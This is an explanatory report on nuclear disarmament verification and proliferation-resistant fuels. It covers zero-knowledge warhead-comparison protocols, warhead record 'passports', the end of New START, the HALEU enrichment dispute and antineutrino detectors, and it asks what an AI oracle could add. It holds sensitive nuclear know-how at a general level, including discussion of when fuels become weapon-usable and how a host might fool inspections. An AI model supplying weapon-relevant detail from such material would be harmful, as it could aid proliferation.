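Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with an example. Alice wants to convince Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. If each cup holds 30, she secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. If the cups really held 30 and 40, Alice could prepare buckets with 70 and 60, but Bob would have a 50% chance of pairing them the wrong way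 and finding 90 and 110.

In the warhead version, published in *Nature* in 2014, neutrons take the place of marbles. A beam of fast neutrons passes through the object and strikes an array of detectors behind it, and dense or thick parts let fewer neutrons through. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe how an inspection could work:

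1. The two sides agree on a total count, *N*max, that every detector should show at the end, and on a statistical test for deviations. They also agree on a reference item.
2. The host makes a batch of detectors. The inspector chooses which ones to use and can take the others home to check their calibration.
3. In private, the host measures how many counts a genuine warhead produces at each detector position. It then exposes each detector to the complement, which is the number of counts needed to bring the total up to *N*max.
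4. The inspector chooses the angle of the items and the energy of the beam, and decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes with which item.
5. The host exposes the items while both sides monitor the beam with their own instruments.
6. Both sides count. An item passes if all its detectors show *N*max, apart from the expected random scatter.
7. The inspector picks some of the detectors to reset and expose again, to confirm that they work.

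Suppose that *N*max is 1,000. Behind a thick part of the warhead, where the beam produces 300 counts, the host preloads 700. Behind a thinner part, where it produces 850, the host preloads 150. Both detectors end at 1,000, the same count an empty detector would reach with nothing in the beam. If a fake let through enough neutrons to produce 400 counts at the thick part, that detector would show 1,100.

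### Why the scatter reveals nothing

Radiation counts vary by chance, and this variation could reveal the secret even if the averages did not. A count that averages 1,000 typically differs from that average by about √1,000, or 32. If the host could set the preload to exactly 700, only the 300 counts from the beam would vary, so the total would scatter around 1,000 by only √300, or about 17. An inspector who saw enough totals could work out the 300 from the scatter.

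The host prevents this by preloading the detectors with neutrons too, so that the preload also varies at random. Both counts then follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. The sum of two independent Poisson counts also follows a Poisson distribution, and its average is the sum of the two averages. The total therefore scatters by √1,000 whether the warhead contributed 300 counts or 850. An inspector could generate the same kind of numbers on a computer without seeing a warhead, so the inspector learns nothing about the design from the results.

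### How repetition raises confidence

If one of two items is a fake, the host's best plan is to prepare one set of detectors for the real item and one for the fake, and hope the inspector pairs each set with the matching item. This works half the time, so the chance that the host goes undetected through five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

Testing a larger group together is more efficient. If one of ten items is fake, only one of the ten ways to place the false preload hides the cheating, so the host has a 1 in 10 chance of escaping detection. Its chance is the same if it replaces all nine items other than the reference, and lower if it replaces between two and eight. With five fakes, it is 1 in 252.

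The inspector also has to allow for a mismatched item that passes by luck. If this happens with probability *β* and there are *n* items, Philippe and colleagues show that the chance of escape is at most

1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten items and a *β* of 10 per cent, the limit is 19 per cent. Three independent rounds would reduce it to 0.7 per cent, but more rounds bring more false alarms. If a genuine item fails 1 per cent of the time, three rounds with ten items give a 26 per cent chance of at least one false failure.

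The host's secrets are safe only if it follows the protocol. If it presents a fake that doesn't match the preload, the detectors show the difference between the fake and the real warhead. John Finney, a physicist at University College London, told Physics World that this was a "nice twist". The inspector can rely on a pass only if it also follows the protocol.

### Cubes of aluminium and steel

Philippe and colleagues built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In place of a warhead, they used blocks of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood. Behind the blocks they placed seven glass tubes in a row, filled with gel containing thousands of tiny droplets heated beyond their boiling point. A fast neutron can make a droplet burst into a visible bubble, while gamma rays have no effect. Bubbles from a second exposure add to those already there, so the host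 can preload a tube without any electronics. Ten minutes under pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets.

The researchers preloaded the tubes with the complement of a reference pattern and tested one matching pattern and four altered ones. A full exposure lasted about four minutes, and they repeated each test ten times and added up the counts to reach an *N*max of 1,191. Their test statistic sums the squared deviations at the seven positions, each divided by its expected variance, so a matching item should score about 7.

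| Item behind the hood | Test statistic | Probability of so large a deviation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern swapped left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The matching item gave a flat result, and three of the changes were unmistakable. Substituting aluminium for steel gave a borderline result, and the researchers suggested a stricter criterion or repeated testing for differences of that size.

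Much of the uncertainty came from the set-up. The tubes differed in sensitivity by 3.7 per cent, and correcting for the difference added noise. So did the host's imperfect measurement of the reference pattern. Because the same measurement error goes into every preload, it could also leak information after many inspections, but the host can reduce it by measuring the reference for longer. Without these two sources of noise, the substituted cube would probably have scored about 34, a deviation that chance produces about once in 60,000 tests.

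Detecting smaller differences requires counting more neutrons. At 1,200 counts the random scatter is about 3 per cent of the total, and reducing it to 0.5 per cent would take 40,000 counts. With the same neutron source and detectors, that would mean about 22 hours of exposure per item for each combination of angle and energy. The experiment also used no nuclear material and tested only one combination, whereas the protocol depends on the inspector being free to choose among several.

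### Resonances

Fast neutrons mainly measure how much material is in their way, so different materials can look alike. Later methods use nuclear resonances, the energies at which nuclei of one isotope absorb radiation especially strongly. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes sending a beam of high-energy X-rays through the warhead and then through a foil whose composition only the host knows. Nuclei in the foil emit radiation at energies characteristic of their isotopes. The inspector records a spectrum that depends on both the warhead and the foil, and can use it to compare two items without being able to separate the warhead's effect from the foil's.

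Hecla and Danagoulian simulated a version with slow neutrons in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (2018). The host puts a mask behind the warhead that is thicker where the warhead is thinner, so that together they look uniform. Engel and Danagoulian demonstrated a related method experimentally in 2019, using ordinary materials. Turturica and Iancu (2023) returned to protecting the secret with software, using a neural network that classifies encrypted measurements without decrypting them.

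### The reference warhead and other objections

In September 2014 specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control met at Sandia National Laboratories to review the 2014 protocol. Their report, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), concludes that the protocol gives the inspector a real role in the measurement but that the comparison with cryptography soon fails. In a typical cryptographic proof, Alice shows that she knows the prime factors of a large number that Bob already has, whereas an inspector has no such public fact to start from. The protocol shows only that the items are the same, so a set of empty containers would pass as easily as a set of warheads.

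The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead that is known to be real. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) suggests that inspectors choose several warheads from deployed missiles and compare them with the items the host presents. At least some deployed warheads must be real, so if all the items match, all are real. Choosing more warheads strengthens the argument. Even if the host had put dummies on half of its missiles, five randomly chosen warheads would all be dummies only 3 per cent of the time, and the host would have given up half of its deployed force for that small chance.

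This is a good reply for warheads on missiles, but less helpful for a retired type that missiles no longer carry. Inspectors also have to keep the reference under seal or guard for years, because they need it at every later inspection. Marleau and colleagues asked whether a protocol could instead link today's items to the reference as it was on the day the inspectors accepted it, or whether someone could prove that this is impossible.

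The Sandia group also worried about accidental leaks from an honest host. If the beam stopped early, the detectors would show part of the preload, and with no beam they would show all of it. If the warhead were a millimetre out of place, its internal edges would appear as neighbouring bands with too many and too few counts. Repeated inspections could reveal smaller errors. A steady error of 0.5 per cent at one detector is six counts out of 1,200, far below the random scatter of 35 in a single inspection. After 300 inspections, the scatter of the average would fall to two counts, and the error would be visible.

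The group suggested shuffling the detectors before the inspector sees them, so that counts no longer correspond to positions. It also suggested using a separate detector to check the beam. It considered letting the host see the results first, but the host could then suppress failures, which would remove much of the confidence gained from the inspector's choices.

The inspector would also like to see the equipment reject something, because a system that can only accept objects proves nothing. But any rejection exposes part of the preload. Re-exposing detectors after the test, as in the 2016 protocol, shows that the tubes respond to neutrons, but not how the whole system reacts to a fake. The group proposed that inspectors bring their own object that should fail, but did not know how to reveal the failure safely. Space War's *Cryptographic technique that may have applicability to future nuclear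 disarmament agreements* lists among the unresolved practical issues whether a state would allow anyone to fire a neutron beam at a live warhead.

Some hosts might want to fail a test, whereas cryptographic proofs assume the prover always wants to convince the checker. Marleau and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein wanted his neighbours to believe he had nuclear weapons, and they suggest that a state might deliberately fail a test now and then to keep others uncertain.

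### Passports for warheads

A radiograph shows what an object is on the day of the test. To follow warheads between inspections, Perry and Zhukov propose giving each one a "passport", a chain of records of every movement, repair or change of status. For example, when American technicians take a warhead out of service for maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas, their computer records the time, place, operation, staff, serial numbers of certain parts, and a link to the previous record.

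Russia receives a commitment instead of the record. A commitment is a short code that a computer calculates from the record and some secret random numbers. Russia cannot work back from the code to the record, and the United States cannot later produce a different record that gives the same code. The United States sends each commitment with a zkSNARK, a compact zero-knowledge proof that the hidden record follows the treaty's rules. One rule might be that a rail journey between two sites takes 72 to 80 hours. If a blizzard delayed a train for a day, the United States could not produce the usual proof and would have to flag the exception and explain it.

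At agreed intervals each side can demand to see selected fields in some of the other's past records, such as the location and the operation. A state can reveal one field and prove mathematically that it belonged to the original record, while keeping the others hidden. The other side can then compare a revealed location with satellite pictures or ask to visit.

Neither country trusts the other's encryption standards, so the system computes each code with both an American and a Russian hash function and joins the results. This protects against forged records as long as one of the two functions is sound. It protects secrecy less well, because either function could leak information about its input even if the other were perfect. The proofs also rely on a one-time setup, and anyone who kept its secret random numbers could forge proofs later, so both countries would have to take part in the setup.

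The prototype takes about 37 minutes to prepare a proof on an ordinary cloud computer, and the other side can check it in about 23 milliseconds. Ten thousand updates a day would take about 260 such computers running nonstop. Perry and Zhukov estimate that storing 30 years of commitments and answers at that rate would take about 22 gigabytes.

The system prevents a state from rewriting its records, but the state can still lie when it first makes them, and a warhead that never entered the records has no passport. Perry and Zhukov reply that both countries need accurate databases for their own safety, since a misplaced warhead could be stolen, and that keeping a second, false set of records would be expensive and might be exposed by foreign intelligence. This is a reasonable argument against large-scale fraud, but a government hiding twenty warheads would need only a small separate list. Perry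 and Zhukov expect the system to complement physical inspections, which could check whether the object at a declared location is a warhead.

### After New START

No treaty currently in force would use either method. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its inspectors could visit the other side's bases at short notice, up to 18 times a year according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

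*The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes how inspections ended long before the treaty did. The United States and Russia stopped visits during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the central limits. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors. American officials saw no sign that Russia had broken out of the limits, but they said in three consecutive annual reports that, without inspections, they could not confirm it had stayed within the warhead limit. Satellites can count silos and submarines far more easily than the warheads inside a missile.

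New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally. President Trump said experts should work on a new treaty instead. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had refused talks on keeping the limits (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

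On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it contained no timetable. In early December 2026, neither the United States nor Russia had a treaty right to inspect the other's strategic weapons, and China had never accepted limits on its strategic weapons. Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first, which may leave some room for talks.

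### What a better answerer could add

An oracle would probably be most useful here for mathematics, because people can check a proof without trusting its source. It could look for the protocol that Marleau and colleagues wanted, which would remove the need to guard a reference warhead for decades, or prove that no such protocol exists. It could also find the most efficient sequence of tests for a given level of confidence, a problem that Philippe and colleagues left for later work, and calculate how much an inspector could learn from small alignment errors.

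Physical assumptions are harder to settle. The protocol assumes that any object significantly different from a warhead will give a different result at some angle and energy. An oracle could search for counterexamples, and inspectors would want to know about them before signing a treaty. The same counterexamples would also be useful to a host that wanted to build a dummy.

An oracle could also design a much more sensitive instrument, but the two sides need more than sensitivity. To certify a device, the host has to rule out every way it might leak secret information, and to authenticate it, the inspector has to rule out every way the host might have rigged it. Both sides therefore need to understand what each part is for. The 2016 experiment has an advantage here because its detectors are glass tubes of gel, and the researchers checked their counting software by counting bubbles by eye on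 large printed photographs.

If engineers on both sides could confirm that an oracle's device worked but could not explain why, each side would have to treat every unexplained part as a possible leak or hidden switch. Tests would offer limited reassurance, because an inspector could not find a switch triggered by a 64-digit number through trial and error. Suspicion would be greater if one of the two governments owned the oracle. Neural networks that classify encrypted measurements already raise a mild form of this problem, because neither side can fully explain their results.

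Philippe, Barak and Glaser describe a trade-off in which simpler devices give more complicated results. A secretive host and a suspicious inspector will usually find a simpler device easier to accept. It may therefore be better to ask an oracle for a detector with fewer parts, which both governments could build separately from the same published plans and compare before bringing either one near a warhead.

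## Fuels designed to be hard to turn into weapons

Reactor monitors, plutonium accounts and warhead tests are ways to check nuclear material more closely without changing it. A resistant fuel would change the material so that anyone who took it would still need a lot of work to make a weapon. That would give inspectors more time to react, even with their current instruments.

An intrinsic barrier is an obstacle in the material or the plant itself, such as an unsuitable mix of isotopes, intense radiation, or a reactor vessel that nobody can open without heavy equipment. Inspections, guards, export licences and treaties are external barriers. Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory (NNL, 2019) notes in a position paper that engineers did not design today's reactors with intrinsic barriers in mind, and that some plants rely on institutional controls to prevent diversion or theft. It wants future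 designers to avoid producing or separating high-quality weapons material.

How well a barrier works depends on who is trying to get past it, so the Generation IV International Forum, through which governments jointly develop new reactor types, assesses threats from states separately from theft and sabotage. A thief has to get the material out quickly and has no enrichment or reprocessing plant to take it to. The state that owns the fuel controls the site, employs the engineers and may have years to prepare. Such a state may need only some extra work to get past a barrier that would stop any criminal gang. Most of the ideas below protect much better against thieves than against governments.

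### Low enrichment and the research reactors

Low enrichment is the most widely used intrinsic barrier. Fuel for ordinary power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Ordinary chemical processing cannot raise that share, because the isotopes of uranium are chemically almost identical. The fuel is therefore of little use to a thief without an enrichment plant, though it gives a state that has one a head start. The barrier weakens as the permitted enrichment rises, because less uranium-238 remains to be removed. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, compared with 21 at 4.5 per cent enrichment and four at just below 20 per cent.

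Governments have tried out this barrier on research reactors, which produce neutrons for science and for medical isotopes. Higher enrichment gives these reactors a more compact core and a more intense supply of neutrons. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability of High-Assay* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, recounts how the United States chose a limit when it began exporting these reactors in the 1950s. Lawrence Hafstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended exporting no uranium enriched above 20 per cent, and capping how much uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent any one country could hold. The United States followed this advice at first but later abandoned the cap. Then, competing for allies, the United States and the Soviet Union ignored the 20 per cent limit as well, and supplied about forty countries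 that had no nuclear weapons with reactors that ran on weapon-grade fuel.

India's nuclear test in 1974 revived the limit, and in 1978 the United States began converting reactors to fuel enriched to below 20 per cent. A converted core needs at least as much uranium-235 as before in the same space. Cutting the enrichment from 93 per cent to just under 20 therefore requires nearly five times as much uranium in total, so engineers had to develop much denser fuels.

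The programme has been slow but, on the whole, successful. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) cites a budget document listing 88 of 200 identified reactors as converted or shut down. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons and preventing their spread, later reported 104, plus five plants that make medical isotopes. It counts the critical assembly at Kyoto University, a very low-power research reactor, as the 111th in its worldwide count.

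These totals overstate what new fuel has achieved, because they include closures. An earlier count in the American Nuclear Society's *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors* gave 71 conversions in nearly 40 countries and 31 permanent shutdowns, so shutdowns made up almost a third of the total. It also recorded that no operating research reactor in Africa still used highly enriched uranium. Closed reactors still need their fuel removed. In June 2026, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported an American-led removal of nuclear material from Venezuela's research reactor, built in the 1960s.

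Conversion protects well against theft, because university campuses and small institutes no longer hold uranium that a thief could use directly in a weapon. It also removes a stock that might tempt the host government, though a government with its own enrichment plant could still enrich the replacement fuel further.

### Thorium and its gamma rays

Thorium is more abundant than uranium but cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. In a reactor, thorium-232 absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps into uranium-233, which splits about as readily as plutonium. Side reactions also produce a little uranium-232. One of its decay products, thallium-208, emits gamma rays of 2.6 MeV, about four times the energy of those from caesium-137, a common industrial source. Chemical processing cannot separate uranium-232 from uranium-233, so the source of the gamma rays stays in the material.

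A thief would face a dangerous dose of gamma rays and would be easy to find with a radiation monitor. But a state that already handles spent fuel has shielded rooms and remote manipulators, so the gamma rays mainly add to its costs. The IAEA accordingly counts uranium-233 as directly usable in a weapon and sets its significant quantity at 8 kg, the same as for plutonium.

Designers can add a second barrier by mixing in uranium-238, which dilutes the uranium-233 just as it dilutes uranium-235 in ordinary fuel. But uranium-238 turns into plutonium in a reactor, which brings back some of the problem that thorium was supposed to avoid. A thorium reactor also needs enriched uranium or plutonium to start.

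### Plutonium that heats itself

A kilogram of plutonium-238 gives off more than 500 watts of heat through radioactive decay, nearly 300 times as much as a kilogram of plutonium-239. Some designers would add neptunium or americium to reactor fuel because both partly turn into plutonium-238 during operation. The heat would make the resulting plutonium awkward to store, transport and work with.

The IAEA recognises the heat from plutonium-238 as a barrier only at extreme concentrations. A state can ask it to exempt plutonium that contains more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, the kind that space agencies use to power probes. Plutonium from ordinary spent fuel contains a few per cent at most. Anything below the 80 per cent threshold counts in full, so raising the share from 2 to 10 per cent would not reduce inspections. Inspectors have reason to be strict, because even common light-water reactors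 produce plutonium that is usable in weapons, as Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. The heat would hinder a thief, who has to move and hide the material, more than a government with a laboratory.

### Burning plutonium

Another approach reduces the world's plutonium. Ordinary plutonium fuel contains uranium-238, some of which turns into new plutonium while the old plutonium burns. If designers replace the uranium with a material that absorbs few neutrons, such as zirconium oxide, the reactor destroys plutonium and makes hardly any.

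A reactor that produces 3 GW of heat and runs 300 days a year splits nearly a tonne of heavy atoms in that time. If all of those atoms were plutonium, eight such reactors could consume the 8 tonnes a year that Rokkasho is designed to separate. Plutonium makes a reactor harder to control, so engineers would probably load only part of each core with such fuel and would need more reactors.

The barrier comes late in the process. Making this fuel requires separated plutonium, which passes through a reprocessing plant and a fuel factory and travels by truck before it reaches the reactor. At those stages it is among the most sensitive materials inspectors handle. Burning plutonium makes sense if a country has already separated it and would otherwise have to guard it indefinitely, but the option of burning it is a much weaker reason to separate more. The American Nuclear Society, which represents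 nuclear engineers and scientists, has nonetheless urged the US government to make parts of its plutonium and uranium-233 stocks available to industry, partly because some proposed reactors are short of fuel.

The NNSA has taken a more modest approach. Its *DNN Sentinel* (2026) announced that the agency would help American companies with proliferation resistance, for example by adjusting a reactor's core to generate less plutonium. Such a reactor still makes some plutonium, but fueling it doesn't require separating any.

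### Sealed cores

A small reactor could leave the factory with enough fuel for a decade or more, run without anyone opening it, and go back to the supplier at the end. The host country would have no store of fresh fuel, no pool of spent fuel and no refuelling machine, so a thief would have to break into a heavy, radioactive vessel. A government could do that, but it would have to shut down the reactor and break the seals, and inspectors or the loss of electricity would probably reveal it. Against a state, the sealed core would therefore mainly provide warning, and only if someone is monitoring the reactor.

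A long-lived core has to start with all the fissile material it will need for years, which usually means higher enrichment. Inspectors cannot count fuel assemblies inside a sealed core, so they would have to verify the core before the factory closed it and then rely on unbroken seals or antineutrino detectors. If the supplier never took the reactor back, the host would be left with spent fuel containing plutonium, and the radiation that makes that fuel hard to handle would weaken every year.

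### What the reviews conclude

Doubts about technical barriers date back to the first efforts to control nuclear weapons. Miller quotes the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, an American plan for international control, which found that civil and military nuclear work require "the same industry and same technology". In 2009 a team led by Robert Bari of Brookhaven National Laboratory compared three reprocessing methods that never isolate pure plutonium with the standard one. The team found that the three methods reduced risk only modestly, and mostly the risk from thieves and terrorists. The IAEA's *Technical Features to Enhance Proliferation Resistance of Nuclear Energy Systems* (2010) surveys several innovative fuel cycles but does not compare them. INPRO, the IAEA's project on innovative reactors, holds that intrinsic and external barriers are both essential.

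No review has found a fuel cycle that is proliferation-proof. An oracle might find a better combination of barriers, but any reactor needs material that sustains a chain reaction, and the neutrons it produces can make more such material from uranium or thorium. Better barriers could therefore make it slower to turn fuel into a weapon and easier to detect the attempt, but inspectors would still have to catch it in time.

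### The dispute over the 20 per cent line

Most new reactor designs would use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20 per cent uranium-235. It allows smaller cores and longer operation between refuellings. The IAEA classes it, like all uranium below 20 per cent, as material that needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, so the agency's goal is to detect diversion within one year.

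In June 2024 Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel challenged that rule in the journal *Science*. Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024), they argued that uranium in the upper part of the range is directly usable in weapons. If it became a standard fuel without new restrictions, they argued, other countries could acquire it openly and be "only days away from a bomb". They proposed an enrichment limit of 10 to 12 per cent for power reactors. If governments kept allowing higher enrichment, they wanted the fuel guarded as strictly as highly enriched uranium and plutonium. They also asked for a new review by the American weapons laboratories.

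The American Nuclear Society (2024) replied that research reactors had used high-assay low-enriched uranium for more than sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It said the paper neglected the difficulty of building a working device, especially from some advanced fuels, and called the remark about days inflammatory. It argued that the IAEA and its members, not the United States alone, should set any new definition. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also found the case unconvincing. They wanted regulators to weigh the risk against the benefits, and thought a lower limit would have a real effect on nuclear technology.

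The exchange continued in *Science* in January 2025. Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* reports the reply from Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel. They said that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, and that the international standards date from a time when only research reactors used this fuel, in small quantities. The second point seems to be their strongest. Hafstad originally advised both an enrichment ceiling and a cap on quantity, but only the ceiling survived. Sixty years without trouble from small cores are weak evidence about power reactors that hold far more of the fuel. The claim of "days" is harder to defend in general, because it applies only to a state that has already prepared everything else. However, the IAEA makes the same cautious assumption when it estimates conversion times, so it would be odd to drop it for this material alone.

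Jill Hruby, then the NNSA's administrator, took neither side, writing in a statement published by NNSA (2025) that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel. Her agency was completing plans to commission a study from the National Academies, and she added that its own reports on the subject were largely classified. Later that year, in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Lyman (2025) pointed out that neither American nor international rules place this fuel in the highest security category, however much of it a site holds. He proposed a threshold above which they should. He also cited public reports in which US national laboratories called its direct use in weapons impractical but not impossible.

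Production has gone ahead under the old enrichment limit. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Energy Department awarded two companies $900 million each to produce high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) in the United States. One of them, General Matter, began preparing its site before it had a production licence. Rules for commercial production, transport and use were still incomplete in June. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports that the department's third round of allocations, made in July, will supply a planned nuclear-powered mission to Mars and a small reactor for the US Air Force.

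The research-reactor programme makes the politics harder, because its replacement fuel is also HALEU. In March 2026 Japan sent 1.7 tonnes of HALEU to the United States from a closed research facility, the largest international uranium shipment the responsible NNSA office had ever made. The NNSA describes HALEU as a benefit to non-proliferation because it reduces the use of weapon-grade uranium. That is true when a reactor converts from fuel enriched to 93 per cent, but a power reactor that switches to HALEU from 5 per cent fuel moves closer to weapon-grade.

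An oracle could probably determine quickly whether a fuel would work in a weapon. But a convincing answer would have to include an explanation, which would mean describing how the fuel could be used in one. The oracle's holders could ask only for a recommended limit, but then people who disagreed with the limit would have no way to check it.

### Whether a "resistant" label spreads reactors

A proliferation-resistant fuel could also justify selling more reactors, and the NNSA's own publicity gives that objection some support. The NNSA tells companies that foreign customers have a strong incentive to choose American designs with high standards of proliferation resistance, and that its help gives American firms an edge in export markets. Gilinsky and Sokolski (2018) argue instead for fewer nuclear exports.

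The best-known evidence for the objection comes from Fuhrmann (2009), who studied more than 2,000 bilateral cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. *Spreading Temptation* found a link between civil nuclear help and weapons programmes. Countries that received help were also more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a power reactor, raised the risk. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. If he is right, a better fuel addresses only part of the problem, since trained engineers remain in the country whatever fuel they learned on.

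*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is a reply to Fuhrmann in the same journal. Kroenig's research links the spread of weapons more narrowly to help with sensitive technology. Cooperation agreements may also partly result from an interest in weapons rather than cause it, since a government that already wants the option of a bomb has a reason to sign them.

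Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries that did seek them, those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. According to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), more than 15 countries have pursued weapons since the first power reactor started, and only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began after launching an energy programme. Miller accepts that these programmes make it technically easier to build a bomb, but he thinks two political effects offset this. Foreign suppliers, visible sites and inspections make a parallel weapons effort easier to discover, and a country that depends on imported reactors and fuel has more to lose from sanctions.

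The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because Fuhrmann counted all civil cooperation and Miller counted only power programmes. For a resistant fuel, Miller's explanation matters more than his totals. If outside scrutiny keeps power programmes civil, exporters who relax inspections because a fuel is resistant would weaken that protection. Wider export by itself would do less damage.

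A resistant fuel reduces the expected number of weapons programmes only if it lowers the risk per country by a larger factor than it raises the number of buyers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten countries would buy reactors and each had a 4 per cent chance of starting a programme, for an expected total of 0.4. If a resistant fuel cut the chance to 3 per cent but persuaded twenty countries to buy, the total would rise to 0.6. A large reduction in the risk per country is hard to count on, because no intrinsic barrier changes a government's motives.

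### From an answer to a licensed fuel

Even if an oracle described an excellent fuel, engineers would still have to make samples and test them in a reactor. Fission fragments swell the fuel and release gas, and neutrons weaken the metal around it. This damage builds up as more atoms fission. A test reactor can speed it up somewhat, but a sample that fissions much faster also runs hotter and may behave differently. Technicians then have to examine the samples in shielded cells, and regulators want enough data to be confident about accidents as well as normal operation.

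The remaining research reactors show how long this work can take. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* says that many of them have unusual designs and demanding requirements that no approved low-enriched fuel can meet. For six high-performance American reactors, engineers chose a dense alloy of uranium and molybdenum. In slides for the nuclear regulator, the NNSA planned four more years of irradiation for the final demonstration alone. Physics Today reported some years ago that the last of the six was due to convert in 2032, 54 years after the programme began, and that the work needed time more than money. Kazakhstan is developing another fuel for a single reactor, and by early 2026 had made full-size experimental graphite blocks containing low-enriched uranium, according to the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion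 Program* (2026).

Fuel factories also need approval. *TRISO approval, HALEU pact advance US nuclear fuel* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the French company Framatome had to get approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before its existing plant in Washington state could make TRISO, a fuel of tiny coated particles. A rule that the NRC issued in October 2026 can shorten the paperwork by letting its reviews of commercial reactors build on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Energy Department or the military. Regulators can't shorten the irradiation itself, though, and for a sealed core meant to run twenty years, nobody could observe a full lifetime before selling the first one.

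Much of the delay in fuel development comes from candidates that fail after years in a reactor. With better predictions of swelling and cracking before the tests begin, an oracle could let engineers irradiate two alloys instead of twenty. It could also design the measurements inspectors would need to account for the new material. The research reactors that still use weapon-grade uranium are probably the best place to start, because a denser low-enriched fuel would replace that uranium, and a description of the fuel would be of little help to anyone who wanted a bomb.

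## Whether new detection methods reach inspectors

A new detection method has to satisfy the inspectors who would use it, the agencies that would pay for it and the governments that would admit it to their sites. In 2019 the NNSA's research office asked a group of neutrino physicists and nuclear engineers whether antineutrino detectors could meet those demands. *Nu Tools* (Akindele, Bowden and colleagues, 2021) presents the group's answer, based on interviews with 41 experts. The group concentrated on people outside physics research, such as safeguards staff, reactor vendors and operators, and specialists in nuclear policy.

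### What 41 experts wanted

The group judged each proposed use by four criteria: whether someone needs a new capability, whether there is an antineutrino signal, whether physicists can build a detector for it, and whether the detector fits the user's limits on cost, staff, time and intrusion. Most earlier studies had dealt only with the signal and the detector. An oracle could probably settle those two, but the need and the user's limits depend on budgets, working routines and agreements between governments.

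| Proposed use | Finding |
|---|---|
| Reactors already under IAEA safeguards | No specific role for the vast majority; existing tools are enough |
| Advanced reactors | Possible role, because counting fuel assemblies may not work |
| Future nuclear deals | Interest in confirming that a reactor is shut down or runs as agreed |
| Helping operators run a reactor | Limited use; the signal is too slow for safety instruments |
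| Finding or watching reactors without consent | Impractical because of size, time, distance and background |
| Spent fuel | Real need at storage casks, but a very weak signal; unlikely to help at underground repositories |
| After an accident | Real need, but the method requires further study |

The interviewees were satisfied with current methods at most reactors, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. An antineutrino detector could add a measurement of power or plutonium content, but nobody at the IAEA was asking for one. The IAEA also could not afford one. It spent about $100,000 per reactor site on equipment over five years, while a demonstration detector cost $1 million to $5 million, or at least fifty years of a site's equipment spending. A government could donate the detector, but the IAEA would normally still have to pay for maintenance, operation and training.

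Satisfaction with current safeguards is weaker evidence that they are adequate at research reactors. About 40 of the 222 in operation had more than 10 MW of thermal power, enough to raise concern about plutonium. Akindele and colleagues note documented cases in which safeguards did not detect operators misusing research reactors. The interviewees still gave these reactors low priority, partly because so few are large enough to raise that concern. The safeguards community also had not agreed on what a better instrument should do.

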